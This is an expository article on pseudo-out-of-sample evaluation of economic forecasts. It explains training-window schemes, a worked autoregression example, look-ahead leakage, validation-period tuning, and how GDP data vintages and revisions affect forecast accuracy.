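# Pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation of economic forecasts and the effect of the training window

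## How a pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation works

A pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation uses existing data to measure how well a model forecasts. The researcher picks a past date, estimates the model using only data up to that date and forecasts the next few quarters. The researcher then compares the forecasts with what happened, moves the date forward by one quarter and repeats the process until the data run out. Economists use the method mainly for quarterly and monthly series such as GDP growth, inflation and unemployment. They usually report the ratio of the model's typical error to that of a simple benchmark.

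The forecast origin is the date at which the researcher pretends to be making the forecast. The training window is the set of past observations used to estimate the model at that origin, and the researcher chooses its length. A short window holds few observations, so the estimates are noisy, while a long window includes decades when the economy may have behaved differently. Two studies of the same model can report different forecast skill simply because their windows differ.

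### Why forecasters replay the past

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will forecast well. Estimation picks the parameters that minimize the errors on the training data, so those errors understate the ones to expect on new data. Ye, Ashley and Guerard say this is why economists testing whether one series helps predict another have long compared forecasts on data left out of the estimation.

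A model that fits past data better can still forecast worse. In an early example, *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee, 1980) tested whether advertising spending in the United States helps to predict consumer spending. It fitted models to 60 quarters of data (1956 to 1970) and tested them on the next 20. Adding past advertising to a model that used only consumption's own past improved the fit by 13 percent, measured by error variance, but made the mean squared error on the test quarters 11 percent worse. A similar model that used past consumption to predict advertising improved the fit by only 4 percent but the forecasts by 17 percent. Twenty quarters make a short test, but ranking the two relationships by fit would have put them in the wrong order for forecasting.

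The cleanest test of a model would be to publish its forecasts and wait for the outcomes. But quarterly data yield only four outcomes a year, so collecting 80 takes 20 years, and few models stay in use that long. Recorded forecasts from the past are also scarce. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) observe that the Diebold-Mariano test, the standard tool for comparing two sets of forecast errors, would have had limited success if economists could have applied it only to survey forecasts. Economists have mostly applied it to simulated forecasts.

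Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, describe the simulation as a second-best answer. Nobody can know the size of the next forecast error, but a researcher can estimate the average size from the errors the same procedure would have made at earlier dates. How good the estimate is depends on how closely those dates resemble the future.

The word "pseudo" comes from Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*. In their example, a researcher who wants a forecast for the first quarter of 1990 estimates the model on data through the fourth quarter of 1989, as if it were the end of 1989. All selection and estimation must use data from before the forecast. But the researcher is working later and knows that a recession began in 1990, which can shape which model, predictors and sample seem worth trying. The data may also differ from what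 was available at the time, since statistical agencies revise many series after first publishing them.

Ashley and his co-authors estimated each model once and used the same coefficients to forecast all 20 test quarters. They mentioned re-estimating every quarter only in a footnote, as the more expensive alternative. Meese and Rogoff's 1983 study of exchange rates is a famous early example of re-estimation at each date. The practice spread as computing became cheaper. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) credits Stock and Watson's 1996 and 1999 papers with making it systematic for large sets of macroeconomic predictors.

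Many economists now treat such an evaluation as the decisive test of a predictor, in large part because of Stock and Watson's 2003 results. They examined up to 43 variables, mostly asset prices such as interest rates and stock prices, in each of seven countries from 1959 to 1999. They found that the usual in-sample significance test was little or no guide to whether a variable had been a reliable predictor, and that a variable that forecast well in one period often failed in the next.

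Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, dispute that the method is more trustworthy than in-sample testing. A researcher who finishes a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise knows how the model did and can try another predictor before publishing, so the exercise protects no better against searching for a lucky specification than an ordinary significance test does. Splitting the sample also throws away information, so in many practical cases a full-sample test is more likely to detect a real relationship.

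Inoue and Kilian's argument about searching is right, and it applies to every study of this kind. Their argument about lost information applies more narrowly. It concerns whether a relationship exists in the population, which they distinguish from the question of which model forecasts better, and their mathematics assumes the relationship is constant over time. Stock and Watson's main finding was that such relationships change. When they do, a full-sample test averages over good and bad periods, whereas a sequence of forecasts can show that a predictor stopped working near the end of the sample.

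### The loop

At each forecast origin the researcher goes through the same steps.

1. Cut the data at the origin. Keep only what a forecaster could have had on that date.
2. Transform the series, for example from levels to growth rates, and standardise them (subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation) with means and standard deviations from the training window alone.
3. Tune the model. Choose the number of lags, the predictors, the strength of any penalty and similar settings from the same data.
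4. Estimate the model's parameters.
5. Forecast the next quarter, and later quarters if the study needs them.
6. Convert the forecasts back to the original units and store each one with its origin, its target quarter and its error.
7. Move the origin forward by one quarter and start again at step 1.
8. After the last origin, average the squared errors separately for each horizon and compare the result with the benchmark's.

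Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026) evaluate forecasts this way in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, using 20 quarterly US series from 1960Q1 to 2024Q3. They first train their models on data from 1960Q1 to 1999Q4 and forecast up to four quarters ahead. They then add one quarter to the training window, re-estimate all the models and forecast again. They estimate on standardised data but convert the forecasts back to the original units before measuring errors, so errors in GDP growth are in percentage points.

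Let $T$ be the number of quarters in the whole sample, $R$ the number in the first training window and $P = T - R$ the number that remain. The horizon $h$ is the number of quarters ahead being forecast. Forecast origins run from quarter $R$ to quarter $T-h$, because the last forecast needs an observed outcome to be compared with. This gives $P-h+1$ forecasts at horizon $h$. Hiraki and colleagues use $R = 160$ and $T = 259$, which allows at most 99 forecasts one quarter ahead and 96 four quarters ahead.

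If $e_{t+h}$ is the error of the forecast made at quarter $t$ for quarter $t+h$, the root mean squared error is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{P-h+1}\sum_{t=R}^{T-h} e_{t+h}^2}$$

and the relative RMSE is the model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's, over the same quarters. A value below 1 means that the model was more accurate. Some studies, Stock and Watson's among them, report the ratio of mean squared errors without the square root. The same result then looks larger: a relative RMSE of 0.90 is a mean squared error ratio of 0.81, so a "19 percent gain" in one study can equal a "10 percent gain" in another.

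### Moving, growing or freezing the training window

Step 1 leaves open where the training window begins. Clark and McCracken set out three schemes, which differ only in the quarters over which the estimation sums the squared errors. For a model that predicts $y$ from variables $x$ with parameters $\beta$, the estimate at origin $t$ is

$$\hat\beta_t = \arg\min_\beta \sum_s \left(y_{s+h} - g(x_s, \beta)\right)^2$$

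where $g$ is the forecasting equation. Under the expanding scheme, which econometricians also call recursive, $s$ runs from 1 to $t-h$, and the window grows by one quarter at each origin. Under the rolling scheme $s$ runs from $t-h-R+1$ to $t-h$, so the window keeps its length and drops its oldest quarter as it takes in a new one. Under the fixed scheme $s$ runs from 1 to $R-h$, and the researcher estimates the model once.

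Anyone who programs the rolling scheme should check whether $R$ counts training pairs or quarters of data. Clark and McCracken's sum has $R$ training pairs, each of which joins the predictors of one quarter to an outcome $h$ quarters later. At the first origin, this requires $h$ quarters of data from before quarter 1. A program that uses only $R$ quarters of data has $R-h$ pairs. This loses only one pair when forecasting one quarter ahead, but with a 40-quarter window and a 20-quarter horizon it halves the number of pairs.

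The schemes rest on different assumptions about the economy. A researcher who uses a fixed window assumes that the initial sample is sufficient for estimation and that the parameters are constant, as *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022) notes. An expanding window also assumes constant parameters, so a quarter from 1960 counts as much as the latest one, but it does not assume that the initial sample is sufficient, and each new quarter improves the estimate. A rolling window suits a relationship that drifts slowly, because old data drop out. It does not locate a sudden break, and for some years after one it mixes data from both regimes.

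*Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of call-centre traffic, notes that the expanding scheme uses more observations, while the rolling scheme handles breaks better but needs an arbitrary window length. To check its results under the rolling scheme, the study set $R$ to 371, the length of its first expanding window. It therefore evaluated both schemes on the same days, which is sensible when comparing them.

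The fixed scheme saves computation because the researcher trains the model only once. The saving is negligible for a regression on quarterly data, but it can matter for models that take hours to train. In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) retrained forecasting models at various intervals on two large retail data sets, one with 30,490 daily sales series and the other with 15,053 weekly ones. Less frequent retraining substantially reduced computation and barely affected the accuracy of point forecasts. However, infrequent retraining is less risky for retail sales over a few years than for macroeconomic data over several decades, so the result does not justify training a model of inflation once in 1985 and evaluating its forecasts through 2020.

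The choice of $R$ also fixes $P$. A larger $R$ gives better estimates at the first origins, while a larger $P$ gives more errors for judging accuracy. Clark and McCracken found that the literature offered largely no guidance on the best split. In published work, the ratio $P/R$ has ranged from 0.05 to 10.

### A worked example

Take nine quarters of invented growth rates, in percent: 4, 3, 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3. The model is a first-order autoregression, which predicts next quarter's growth from this quarter's:

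$$y_{t+1} = a + b\,y_t$$

Let $R$ be 5 quarters, so $P$ is 4 and the origins are quarters 5, 6, 7 and 8. The benchmark is the no-change forecast, which predicts that next quarter's growth will equal this quarter's.

At origin 5 the window holds the values 4, 3, 1, 1, 2. They form four training pairs: 4 followed by 3, 3 followed by 1, 1 followed by 1, and 1 followed by 2. Least squares gives $a = 1$ and $b = 1/3$. The latest value is 2, so the forecast for quarter 6 is 1 + 2/3 = 1.67. The outcome was 1, so the error (outcome minus forecast) is −0.67.

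At origin 6 the expanding window gains the pair "2 followed by 1". The estimates become $a = 0.82$ and $b = 0.35$, and the forecast for quarter 7 is 1.18. Growth was 3, so the error was 1.82. The same procedure at origins 7 and 8 gives errors of 0.04 and 1.16. The four squared errors sum to 5.12, so the RMSE is $\sqrt{5.12/4} = 1.13$. The no-change forecasts have errors of −1, 2, −1 and 1, for an RMSE of 1.32. The relative RMSE of the autoregression is 1.13/1.32 = 0.86.

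A rolling window of five quarters gives a different answer, and so does a fixed one.

| Origin | Outcome next quarter | Expanding | Rolling | Fixed | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.67 | 2 |
| RMSE | | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| Relative RMSE | | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

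The autoregression beats the benchmark by 14 percent with the expanding window but loses to it by 7 percent with the rolling window, although the model, the data and the scored quarters are the same. Most of the deterioration comes from the forecast at origin 7. The rolling window there holds four pairs (1 followed by 1, 1 by 2, 2 by 1, 1 by 3), and least squares gives a slope of −1 and an intercept of 3. The latest growth rate is 3, higher than any predictor value in the window, and the line extrapolates to a forecast of zero. Four forecasts are too few to rank the schemes, and nobody would estimate a regression on four pairs, but real studies do estimate models with dozens of parameters on 40 or 60 quarters, where the same kind of noise affects the estimates.

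### Forecasts several quarters ahead

A researcher can forecast several quarters ahead in two ways. For an iterated forecast, the researcher applies a one-quarter model repeatedly, using each quarter's forecast as if it were data to forecast the next quarter. For a direct forecast, the researcher uses a separate equation for each horizon, with the outcome $h$ quarters ahead on the left-hand side.

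At origin 5 of the example, the iterated forecast for quarter 7 takes the forecast of 1.67 for quarter 6 and feeds it back into the model: 1 + 1.67/3 = 1.56. For the direct forecast, the researcher regresses each value on the value two quarters earlier. Only three pairs are available: 4 with 1 (quarters 1 and 3), 3 with 1 (quarters 2 and 4) and 1 with 2 (quarters 3 and 5). The fitted line has an intercept of 2.29 and a slope of −0.36, which gives a forecast of 1.57, close to the iterated forecast only by coincidence.

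The last pair in the direct regression joins quarter 3 to quarter 5. The next would join quarter 4 to quarter 6, but the forecaster does not know the outcome for quarter 6 at origin 5. In general, the latest outcome available at origin $t$ is $y_t$, which is paired with the predictors from quarter $t-h$. This is why Clark and McCracken's sums stop at $t-h$. A programmer can easily get this wrong by shifting the outcome column by $h$ rows once, for the whole data set, and then keeping every row whose predictors date from quarter $t$ or earlier. The last $h$ rows then contain outcomes from after the origin, including the value to be forecast. In the example, this mistake adds two pairs and moves the forecast from 1.57 to 1.65, towards the outcome of 3.

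Long forecast horizons leave fewer observations for estimation. *Financial-cycle ratios and medium-term predictions of GDP* (2021) predicts US output up to 20 quarters ahead and scores its forecasts over 1990 to 2017. To forecast 1990Q1 from 20 quarters earlier, the first window has to end in 1985Q1. That window starts in 1968Q2 and holds 68 quarters, but a 20-quarter direct equation can use at most 48 pairs of predictors and outcomes from it, the last of which matches predictors from 1980Q1 with the outcome in 1985Q1.

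In theory, iterated forecasts are more efficient if the one-quarter model is right, but they compound its mistakes if it is wrong, which makes direct forecasts more robust. Marcellino et al. (2006) tested this on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002 in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, using linear models with one or two variables. Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, particularly where the models could include many lags, and their advantage grew with the horizon. *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* stresses that neither approach dominates in general, because the ranking depends on the sample size, the horizon and how the researcher selects lags. Nearly all the studies of asset prices that Stock and Watson reviewed used direct forecasts.

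### Look-ahead leakage

The misplaced training pair is one case of look-ahead leakage, in which information from after the forecast origin enters the forecast. Replacing every value dated after the origin with random numbers and rerunning the code catches many such errors. If the forecast changes, the code has a leak.

Two-sided filters fail this test. They smooth each observation using its neighbours on both sides, as a centred moving average does, so the smoothed value for 1985 depends partly on 1986. Seasonal adjustment often works this way. Ashley and colleagues found odd correlations between advertising and consumption at lags of five and seven quarters and suspected the official seasonal adjustment. When they used unadjusted consumption figures, most of the oddity disappeared. Their advertising series was still adjusted, which they expected to bias the results towards finding that advertising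 drives consumption. They found no such effect, so this flaw does not undermine their conclusion. When a filter leaks later data into forecasts, forecasts that were excellent for years often become ordinary at the end of the sample, where the filter has no later data to use.

Standardising on the full sample is a subtler mistake, because its effect depends on the model. In an ordinary least squares regression with an intercept, it is harmless because rescaling a predictor leaves the forecast unchanged. In a penalised regression, the scale of each predictor affects how strongly the penalty shrinks its coefficient, and in a neural network it affects how training proceeds. If volatility rose late in the sample, a full-sample standard deviation leaks that information into forecasts made at the first origin. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation from the training data at each origin prevents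 this.

Choosing variables on the full sample does more damage, given Stock and Watson's findings on unstable predictors. A researcher who screens 40 candidates on data from 1960 to 2020 and then forecasts 1990 with the best five has chosen them partly because they worked after 1990. Such studies tend to report steady gains across the whole evaluation sample, which real predictors rarely produce. Rerunning the screening at each forecast origin removes the leak. Milder leaks are common and hard to avoid. *MACROCAST* (2026), a study of a forecasting model trained for real-time use, takes its rules for transforming each series and its list of excluded series from a 2016 paper that chose both using the full revised sample. The study acknowledges that a forecaster in 1999, when its evaluation begins, would not have had this information.

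The random-number test misses publication lags, because a value can belong to a quarter before the origin but be released after it. The first official estimate of US GDP for the fourth quarter of 1989 appeared in January 1990, so an evaluation that uses data "through 1989:IV" at the end of 1989 gives the model information that became available only weeks later. Monthly indicators come out on different days, so at any moment some series include more recent months than others, which forecasters call the ragged edge. *MACROCAST* handles this by setting the origin at the month in which a data release appears and training only on data through the month before. Ignoring the lag exaggerates accuracy most at short horizons, and it favours the model over any survey forecaster who had to answer before the figures came out.

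Some leakage happens outside the loop. A language model trained on recent text may already contain the history it is supposed to forecast, and truncating the numerical data does not remove it. The researcher's choices can also leak later information. *Financial-cycle ratios and medium-term predictions of GDP* compares an expanding window with rolling windows of 40, 60 and 80 quarters, and reports results for the expanding one because it generally gave the lowest errors. A forecaster in 1990 could not have made that comparison, since the errors arose between 1990 and 2017. The study discloses this in a footnote, so readers can allow for it.

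### Tuning on a validation period

The window comparison in that footnote is an example of a broader mistake, tuning a model on the same quarters used to score it. Modern forecasting models have many settings, called hyperparameters, that estimation does not determine, such as the number of layers in a neural network, the strength of the penalty that keeps its weights small, and the number of lags. If the researcher tries 100 combinations in the loop and reports the best, each forecast still uses only data available at its origin, but the best combination's score is partly due to luck in those particular quarters.

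Chi and colleagues show the standard remedy. They forecast the monthly change in the US unemployment rate from 130 economic and financial series that begin in 1960, using an expanding window throughout. Two dates divide the forecasts. Those for February 1980 to January 2000 form the validation period, and those from then until December 2024 form the test period. (The article gives January 2024 as the end of its data, so one of the two end dates is presumably a slip.)

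In the validation period, the researchers run the whole loop for every candidate setting, re-estimating the parameters each month on all earlier data and forecasting the next month. The candidates have zero, one or two hidden layers, layers of two, four or eight units, several activation functions and 40 penalty strengths. With eight target measures, the researchers count about 11,500 training jobs. They choose the settings with the smallest average loss over the period and keep them fixed in the test period, where they still re-estimate the parameters every month. Chi and colleagues say the validation scores are not genuine out-of-sample results, because the settings were chosen for how well they performed in those years, so only the test period counts as evidence.

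Their tables show how much tuning on the test period can inflate a result. Their index of complexity runs from 0, where the forecast ignores all predictors, to 1, where the model has no penalty. One target is the 95th percentile of the unemployment change, which the actual change should exceed in only one month out of 20. For this target, the best complexity in the validation period was 0.1, which cut the loss by 20 percent relative to the constant forecast. The same setting cut the loss by 17 percent in the test period, but the best setting there was 0.2, which cut it by 29 percent. A researcher who had tuned on the test period would have reported 29 percent instead of 17. The standard errors are wide enough that the two settings may not truly differ, and in that case picking the better one afterwards inflates the result.

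With no penalty, the network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its test loss on the same target was 30 percent worse than the constant forecast's. On most other targets, similar degrees of complexity worked best in the validation and test periods, and the authors conclude that choosing the settings caused only limited overfitting. They expect the gap between the periods to stay small when there are few settings to choose and no major structural change. They call their test forecasts "fully real-time", which is too strong because, as they acknowledge, the exercise leaves out staggered data releases and revisions.

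This design leaves the validation period out of the test. Chi and colleagues used 20 years of monthly forecasts for validation, which took up 240 of more than 500 observations. In a quarterly study, the same 20 years would take up 80 quarters of an evaluation sample that may have little more than 100. A researcher short of data can instead repeat the tuning at each forecast origin, scoring the candidate settings on the few years just before it. This keeps more quarters for the test, but it requires much more computing, and with short validation periods the chosen settings may jump from one origin to the next.

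## Choosing the data vintage

Cutting the data at the forecast origin removes the later quarters but keeps all later revisions to the earlier ones, which can continue for years. A researcher who downloads US GDP growth today and deletes everything after 1990 has figures that no forecaster saw in 1990.

A vintage is a data series as it stood on a given date. The researcher has to choose a vintage for the inputs to each forecast, the past data used to estimate the model, and the outcomes used to score the forecasts.

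### Why GDP figures change

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, normally publishes an "advance" estimate about a month after the quarter ends. At that point some sources cover only two of the quarter's three months, so the BEA makes assumptions about the third, as it explained after an unusually large revision (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2011). Second and third estimates follow at monthly intervals. Annual revisions then add slower and more thorough sources, such as the Census Bureau's yearly surveys of manufacturers and retailers, and regularly cover the latest three years (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2011 (advance estimate)*, 2011). Every few years a comprehensive revision also changes definitions and can alter the whole history of the series.

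GDP estimates can change substantially after their first release, as they did for the fourth quarter of 2008, the worst of the financial crisis. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product Fourth Quarter of 2008 (Advance)* (2009) put the fall in GDP at an annual rate of 3.8 percent. Four weeks later, *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (2009) put it at 6.2 percent, mainly because the agency had cut its figures for inventories, exports and consumer purchases of nondurable goods. The third estimate, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2009), was little changed. The largest later revision came in July 2011, and a comparison table from April 2020 lists the fall as 8.4 percent (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020).

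| Date of the figure | Release | GDP growth in 2008Q4 (percent, annual rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2009 | Advance | −3.8 |
| 27 February 2009 | Second (then called "preliminary") | −6.2 |
| 26 March 2009 | Third (then called "final") | −6.3 |
| Just before July 2011 | After earlier revisions | −6.8 |
| 29 July 2011 | Annual revision | −8.9 |
| 29 April 2020 | Then current | −8.4 |

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) says early source data are less reliable in recessions because some firms close and others return incomplete surveys or none. But revisions are large in ordinary times too. For 1983 to 2009, BEA calculated the average absolute change in quarterly growth between the advance estimate and later releases. It was 0.53 percentage points for the second estimate, 1.02 points for the first annual revision, and 1.31 points for the latest figure. The third estimate uses two more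 months of reports than the advance estimate but was no closer to the latest figure (1.32 points). Most of the change comes from the annual and comprehensive revisions.

Revisions seldom turn growth into contraction or the reverse. The 2011 revision changed growth by 0.9 points on average over 13 quarters but did not change its sign in any of them. However, BEA first reported negative growth for the first quarter of 2015 and later revised it to positive (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2015).

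The effect of data revisions on a forecasting study depends on whether the revisions were predictable. If the first release makes full use of the information available to the statistical agency, later revisions are news, meaning that nobody could have forecast them. If the first release contains errors that follow a pattern, the revisions are partly predictable, and economists call them noise.

### Three designs and their costs

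In a full real-time evaluation, the researcher uses only the data vintage that was available at each forecast origin. This reproduces the forecaster's position most closely but takes the most work. It requires an archive of every vintage of every series in the model, which rules out many predictors, and the researcher has to deal with changes in base year and definitions between vintages.

A quasi-real-time evaluation uses one recent data file and cuts it off at each forecast origin. Most studies with large sets of predictors work this way, including that of Chi and colleagues. The drawback is that the model uses better numbers than a forecaster had at the time. Suppose the model is an autoregression with a slope of one third and the origin is mid-February 2009. The latest growth figure, for the fourth quarter of 2008, was then −3.8. The April 2020 vintage has −8.4 for that quarter, which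 lowers the forecast for the first quarter of 2009 by about 1.5 points even if the coefficients are identical. BEA's July 2011 figure for the first quarter was −6.7, so the revised data would bring the forecast closer to the outcome, an improvement unavailable to a forecaster at the time.

The simplest design uses the latest vintage throughout, without truncating it at each forecast date. The researcher computes trends, filters and sometimes the coefficients once, on the full sample, and uses them to produce the "forecasts". The results contain all the look-ahead leakage described in the previous section as well as the effect of revisions, so they measure in-sample fit. They are still useful for comparison. Full-sample results differ from quasi-real-time results because they use later quarters, whereas quasi-real-time results differ from full real-time results only because of revisions.

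The choice of vintage matters less for some predictors than for others. Interest rates, exchange rates and stock prices are market records that need almost no correction, so the asset prices that Stock and Watson tested are nearly the same in every vintage. Industrial production, employment, retail sales and the money supply differ between vintages because they are revised.

### Archives of past vintages

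The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* is the standard source for the United States. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, described it as quarterly snapshots of the major series, built for uses such as evaluating forecasts. The bank now updates it at the end of each month. Each variable has its own file with one column per vintage, and each column holds the series' entire history as it was publicly available at that date. According to the notes in the Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* for the GDP price index, the base period varies across vintages. Growth rates therefore need to be calculated from two values in the same column, because dividing a level in one column by a level in another can mix two base years and produce an absurd result.

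ALFRED, the archive of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covers many more series. It stores each value with the dates between which it was current. The St. Louis Fed's *ALFRED®* page gives the example of the unemployment rate for January 1990, which was 5.3 percent when the government first reported it and 5.4 percent from March 1996. ALFRED shares its web service with FRED, the bank's ordinary database, which is a common source of mistakes. According to the St. Louis Fed's *FRED® versus ALFRED®*, the service returns today's data by default, so a program that does not set the two date options (`realtime_start` and `realtime_end`) downloads revised figures without warning.

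Archives contain two kinds of mistakes, which researchers should treat differently. Some were in the original publication. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* describes a spurious 300 percent spike in the 6 January 2021 release of an index of economic policy uncertainty, which the compilers corrected the next day. A forecaster working on 6 January would have seen the spike, so it belongs in a real-time evaluation. Other mistakes arose when archivists typed in old publications. The Philadelphia Fed's *Changes to the Real-Time Data Set* records that the February 1980 vintage of a money supply series once held figures that were not seasonally adjusted, and that several vintages of the money series were missing. The bank has since fixed both problems. Because such corrections continue, researchers should state when they downloaded their vintages.

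The shutdown of the US federal government from 1 October to 12 November 2025 disrupted the usual release schedule. BEA replaced the advance and second estimates of GDP for the third quarter of 2025 with a single "initial" estimate, published on 23 December. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not conduct its household survey for October, so there is no unemployment rate for that month. A real-time program needs explicit rules for both gaps. At a forecast origin in mid-November 2025, the latest GDP figure was for the second quarter, so a forecast of the current quarter was two quarters ahead of the data instead of the usual one. The first release for the third quarter also uses more complete source data than other first releases.

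### Which vintage to estimate on

Even with full real-time data, researchers must choose which vintages to use for estimation. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of “Real-Time” Data in Economic Forecasting*, argue that they should generally avoid estimating the model at each forecast origin on all the data in the newest vintage then available, although this is the natural approach and the one professional forecasters use. The early years of that vintage have been revised many times, while the last few quarters, from which the forecast starts, have hardly been revised at all.

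Write $y_t^{(s)}$ for GDP growth in quarter $t$ as published at date $s$, and $x_t^{(s)}$ for the predictors. At origin $T$ the forecaster has fresh predictors, $x_T^{(T)}$, and GDP figures up to the previous quarter. Koenig and colleagues compare three regressions on the past quarters $t$:

1. first-release GDP, $y_t^{(t)}$, on the predictors as they stood at the time, $x_t^{(t)}$;
2. GDP from the newest vintage, $y_t^{(T-1)}$, on the predictors as they stood at the time, $x_t^{(t)}$;
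3. GDP from the newest vintage, $y_t^{(T-1)}$, on predictors from the newest vintage, $x_t^{(T)}$.

In every case the forecaster then puts the fresh $x_T^{(T)}$ into the estimated equation, so the regression needs to estimate the relationship between fresh predictors and GDP. The third regression instead estimates the relationship between revised predictors and GDP.

The third regression can even show a relationship where none exists. BEA builds GDP partly from the same reports that feed the predictors, so revisions to the two tend to move together. In 2011 the Census Bureau lowered its figure for total retail sales in 2009 by 0.9 percent, and BEA carried the change into its consumer spending estimates. Fitting an equation to the revised figures makes this shared movement look like predictive power in retail sales, but the forecaster has only the unrevised figure at the forecast origin.

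The case for first releases on the left-hand side is less obvious, especially for someone who wants to forecast the final figure. It assumes that revisions are news. Let $\omega_t$ be the part of first-release GDP growth that the predictors miss and $\nu_t$ the later revision. If $\nu_t$ is unpredictable, the error in the second regression has variance

$$\operatorname{var}(\omega_t + \nu_t) = \operatorname{var}(\omega_t) + \operatorname{var}(\nu_t)$$

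while in the first regression it is only $\operatorname{var}(\omega_t)$. Both regressions are right on average, but the first gives more precise coefficients because it leaves out noise that the predictors cannot explain.

Koenig and colleagues tested this by forecasting current-quarter US GDP growth. Their predictors were five monthly changes in each of employment, industrial production and real retail sales. The training window started in 1980Q1 and expanded, and the 32 forecasts ran from 1990Q1 to 1997Q4. The next table gives the RMSE in percentage points against three versions of GDP growth. The benchmark is the Blue Chip consensus, an average of business forecasters' predictions.

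| Data used in estimation | Scored against January 1999 figures | Against third release | Against advance release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-release GDP, predictors as they stood at the time | 1.40 | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| First releases only, including lagged predictors | 1.59 | | |
| Newest-vintage GDP, predictors as they stood at the time | 1.62 | | |
| Newest vintage throughout | 1.71 | 1.27 | 1.07 |
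| January 1999 vintage throughout (quasi-real-time) | 1.86 | | |
| Blue Chip consensus | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.99 |

With the usual approach, the model is 16 percent less accurate than the Blue Chip consensus. When the researcher estimates the same model on data as they stood at the time, with the same predictors and quarters, it is 5 percent more accurate than the consensus. Data as they stood at the time include revisions already published by then, so the January figure in a March data set may be a revised one. Using only the first release of every predictor discards those revisions and reduces accuracy.

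With 32 forecasts, the gap between 1.40 and 1.48 could easily be chance. The first training window had 40 quarters for estimating 16 coefficients, and extra estimation noise does the most damage in that setting. Koenig and colleagues came close to rejecting the assumption that revisions are news. When they regressed GDP revisions on the first release and the monthly indicators together, the p-value was 0.055 and the regression explained about 16 percent of the variation. The method also combines first releases from before and after changes in definition, so they suggest testing for a structural break at each major change in method and adding a dummy variable where they find one.

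The benefit of using first-release instead of revised GDP on the left-hand side shrinks as the training window gets longer. For a model with one predictor, Koenig and colleagues calculated that the switch should reduce the variance of the forecast errors by 6.5 percent with 20 observations, or about 3 percent in RMSE. With 200 observations the reduction is only 0.7 percent, which hardly justifies the effort.

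Newest-vintage predictors probably cause more trouble for long windows than for short ones. Annual revisions regularly cover three years, so at any forecast origin about 12 quarters have not yet been through the full round. Those quarters make up 30 percent of a 40-quarter window but only 7.5 percent of a 160-quarter one, so the long window is estimated almost entirely on old, heavily revised data. A study that compares window lengths on newest-vintage data changes this mixture along with the length, and its results combine the two effects. Koenig and colleagues used only an expanding window, so they did not measure how the problem varies with window length.

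### Which figure to score against

To score forecasts, the researcher has to choose which published figure to treat as the truth. For US real GDP growth in 2008Q4, a forecast of −3 percent is better than one of −5 percent against the advance estimate of −3.8 percent, with an error of 0.8 points compared with 1.2. Against the third estimate of −6.3 percent, the −5 forecast is better, with an error of 1.3 points compared with 3.3. The squared error of the −5 forecast is 1.4 against the advance estimate and 15.2 against the July 2011 figure of −8.9 percent, so the same forecast can add about ten times as much to the total squared error under one vintage as under another.

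Averaged over many quarters, the choice has a more regular effect. The error against the latest figure equals the error against the first release plus the revision. If revisions are unpredictable, then

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{latest}} \approx \text{MSE}_{\text{first}} + \overline{\nu^2}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and the last term is the average squared revision. That term is the same for every forecaster. It raises all the RMSEs and pushes their ratios towards 1, so later figures make a good model look less impressive. In Koenig and colleagues' results the added amount was 1.35 for their preferred model and 1.21 for the Blue Chip consensus, roughly equal as the formula implies. The model's relative RMSE against the consensus was 0.79 on the advance release, 0.85 on the third and 0.95 on the January 1999 figures. The ranking of the three forecasts they compared stayed the same, but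 the reported gain fell from 21 percent to 5 percent.

There is a case for each choice. Koenig and colleagues treat the latest figures as the best available record of what happened, but note that households and firms act on the early releases. The latest figures have two practical drawbacks. First, they include changes in definition that no forecaster could have anticipated. In its 2009 comprehensive revision, the Bureau of Economic Analysis changed classifications and definitions as well as data, and lowered growth for 2008 as a whole from 1.1 to 0.4 percent. Second, they keep changing, so studies from 2011 and 2020 would score the same forecast of 2008Q4 against different numbers. The Bureau's 2023 update raised average growth even for 2009 to 2019, by 0.1 percentage points.

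The third release is a reasonable main choice for GDP because it keeps most definitional changes out of the score and stays fixed once published. The Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* page lists ready-made files of first-, second- and third-release growth rates for GDP, its components, prices and employment. Adding the latest figures as a second column takes one line of code and shows how much the gain depends on the choice of release. All forecasters in a comparison need to be scored against the same outcome, and each model should ideally be estimated on the kind of figure it will be scored on.

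### How much revised data flatter a model

Revised data distort an evaluation most when the predictor was improved with hindsight. Diebold and Rudebusch found in 1991 that the US index of leading indicators, which had seemed to help predict industrial production, did much worse when they used the index as published at the time. Its compilers had repeatedly changed its components and weights, and the revised series applied those improvements to earlier years.

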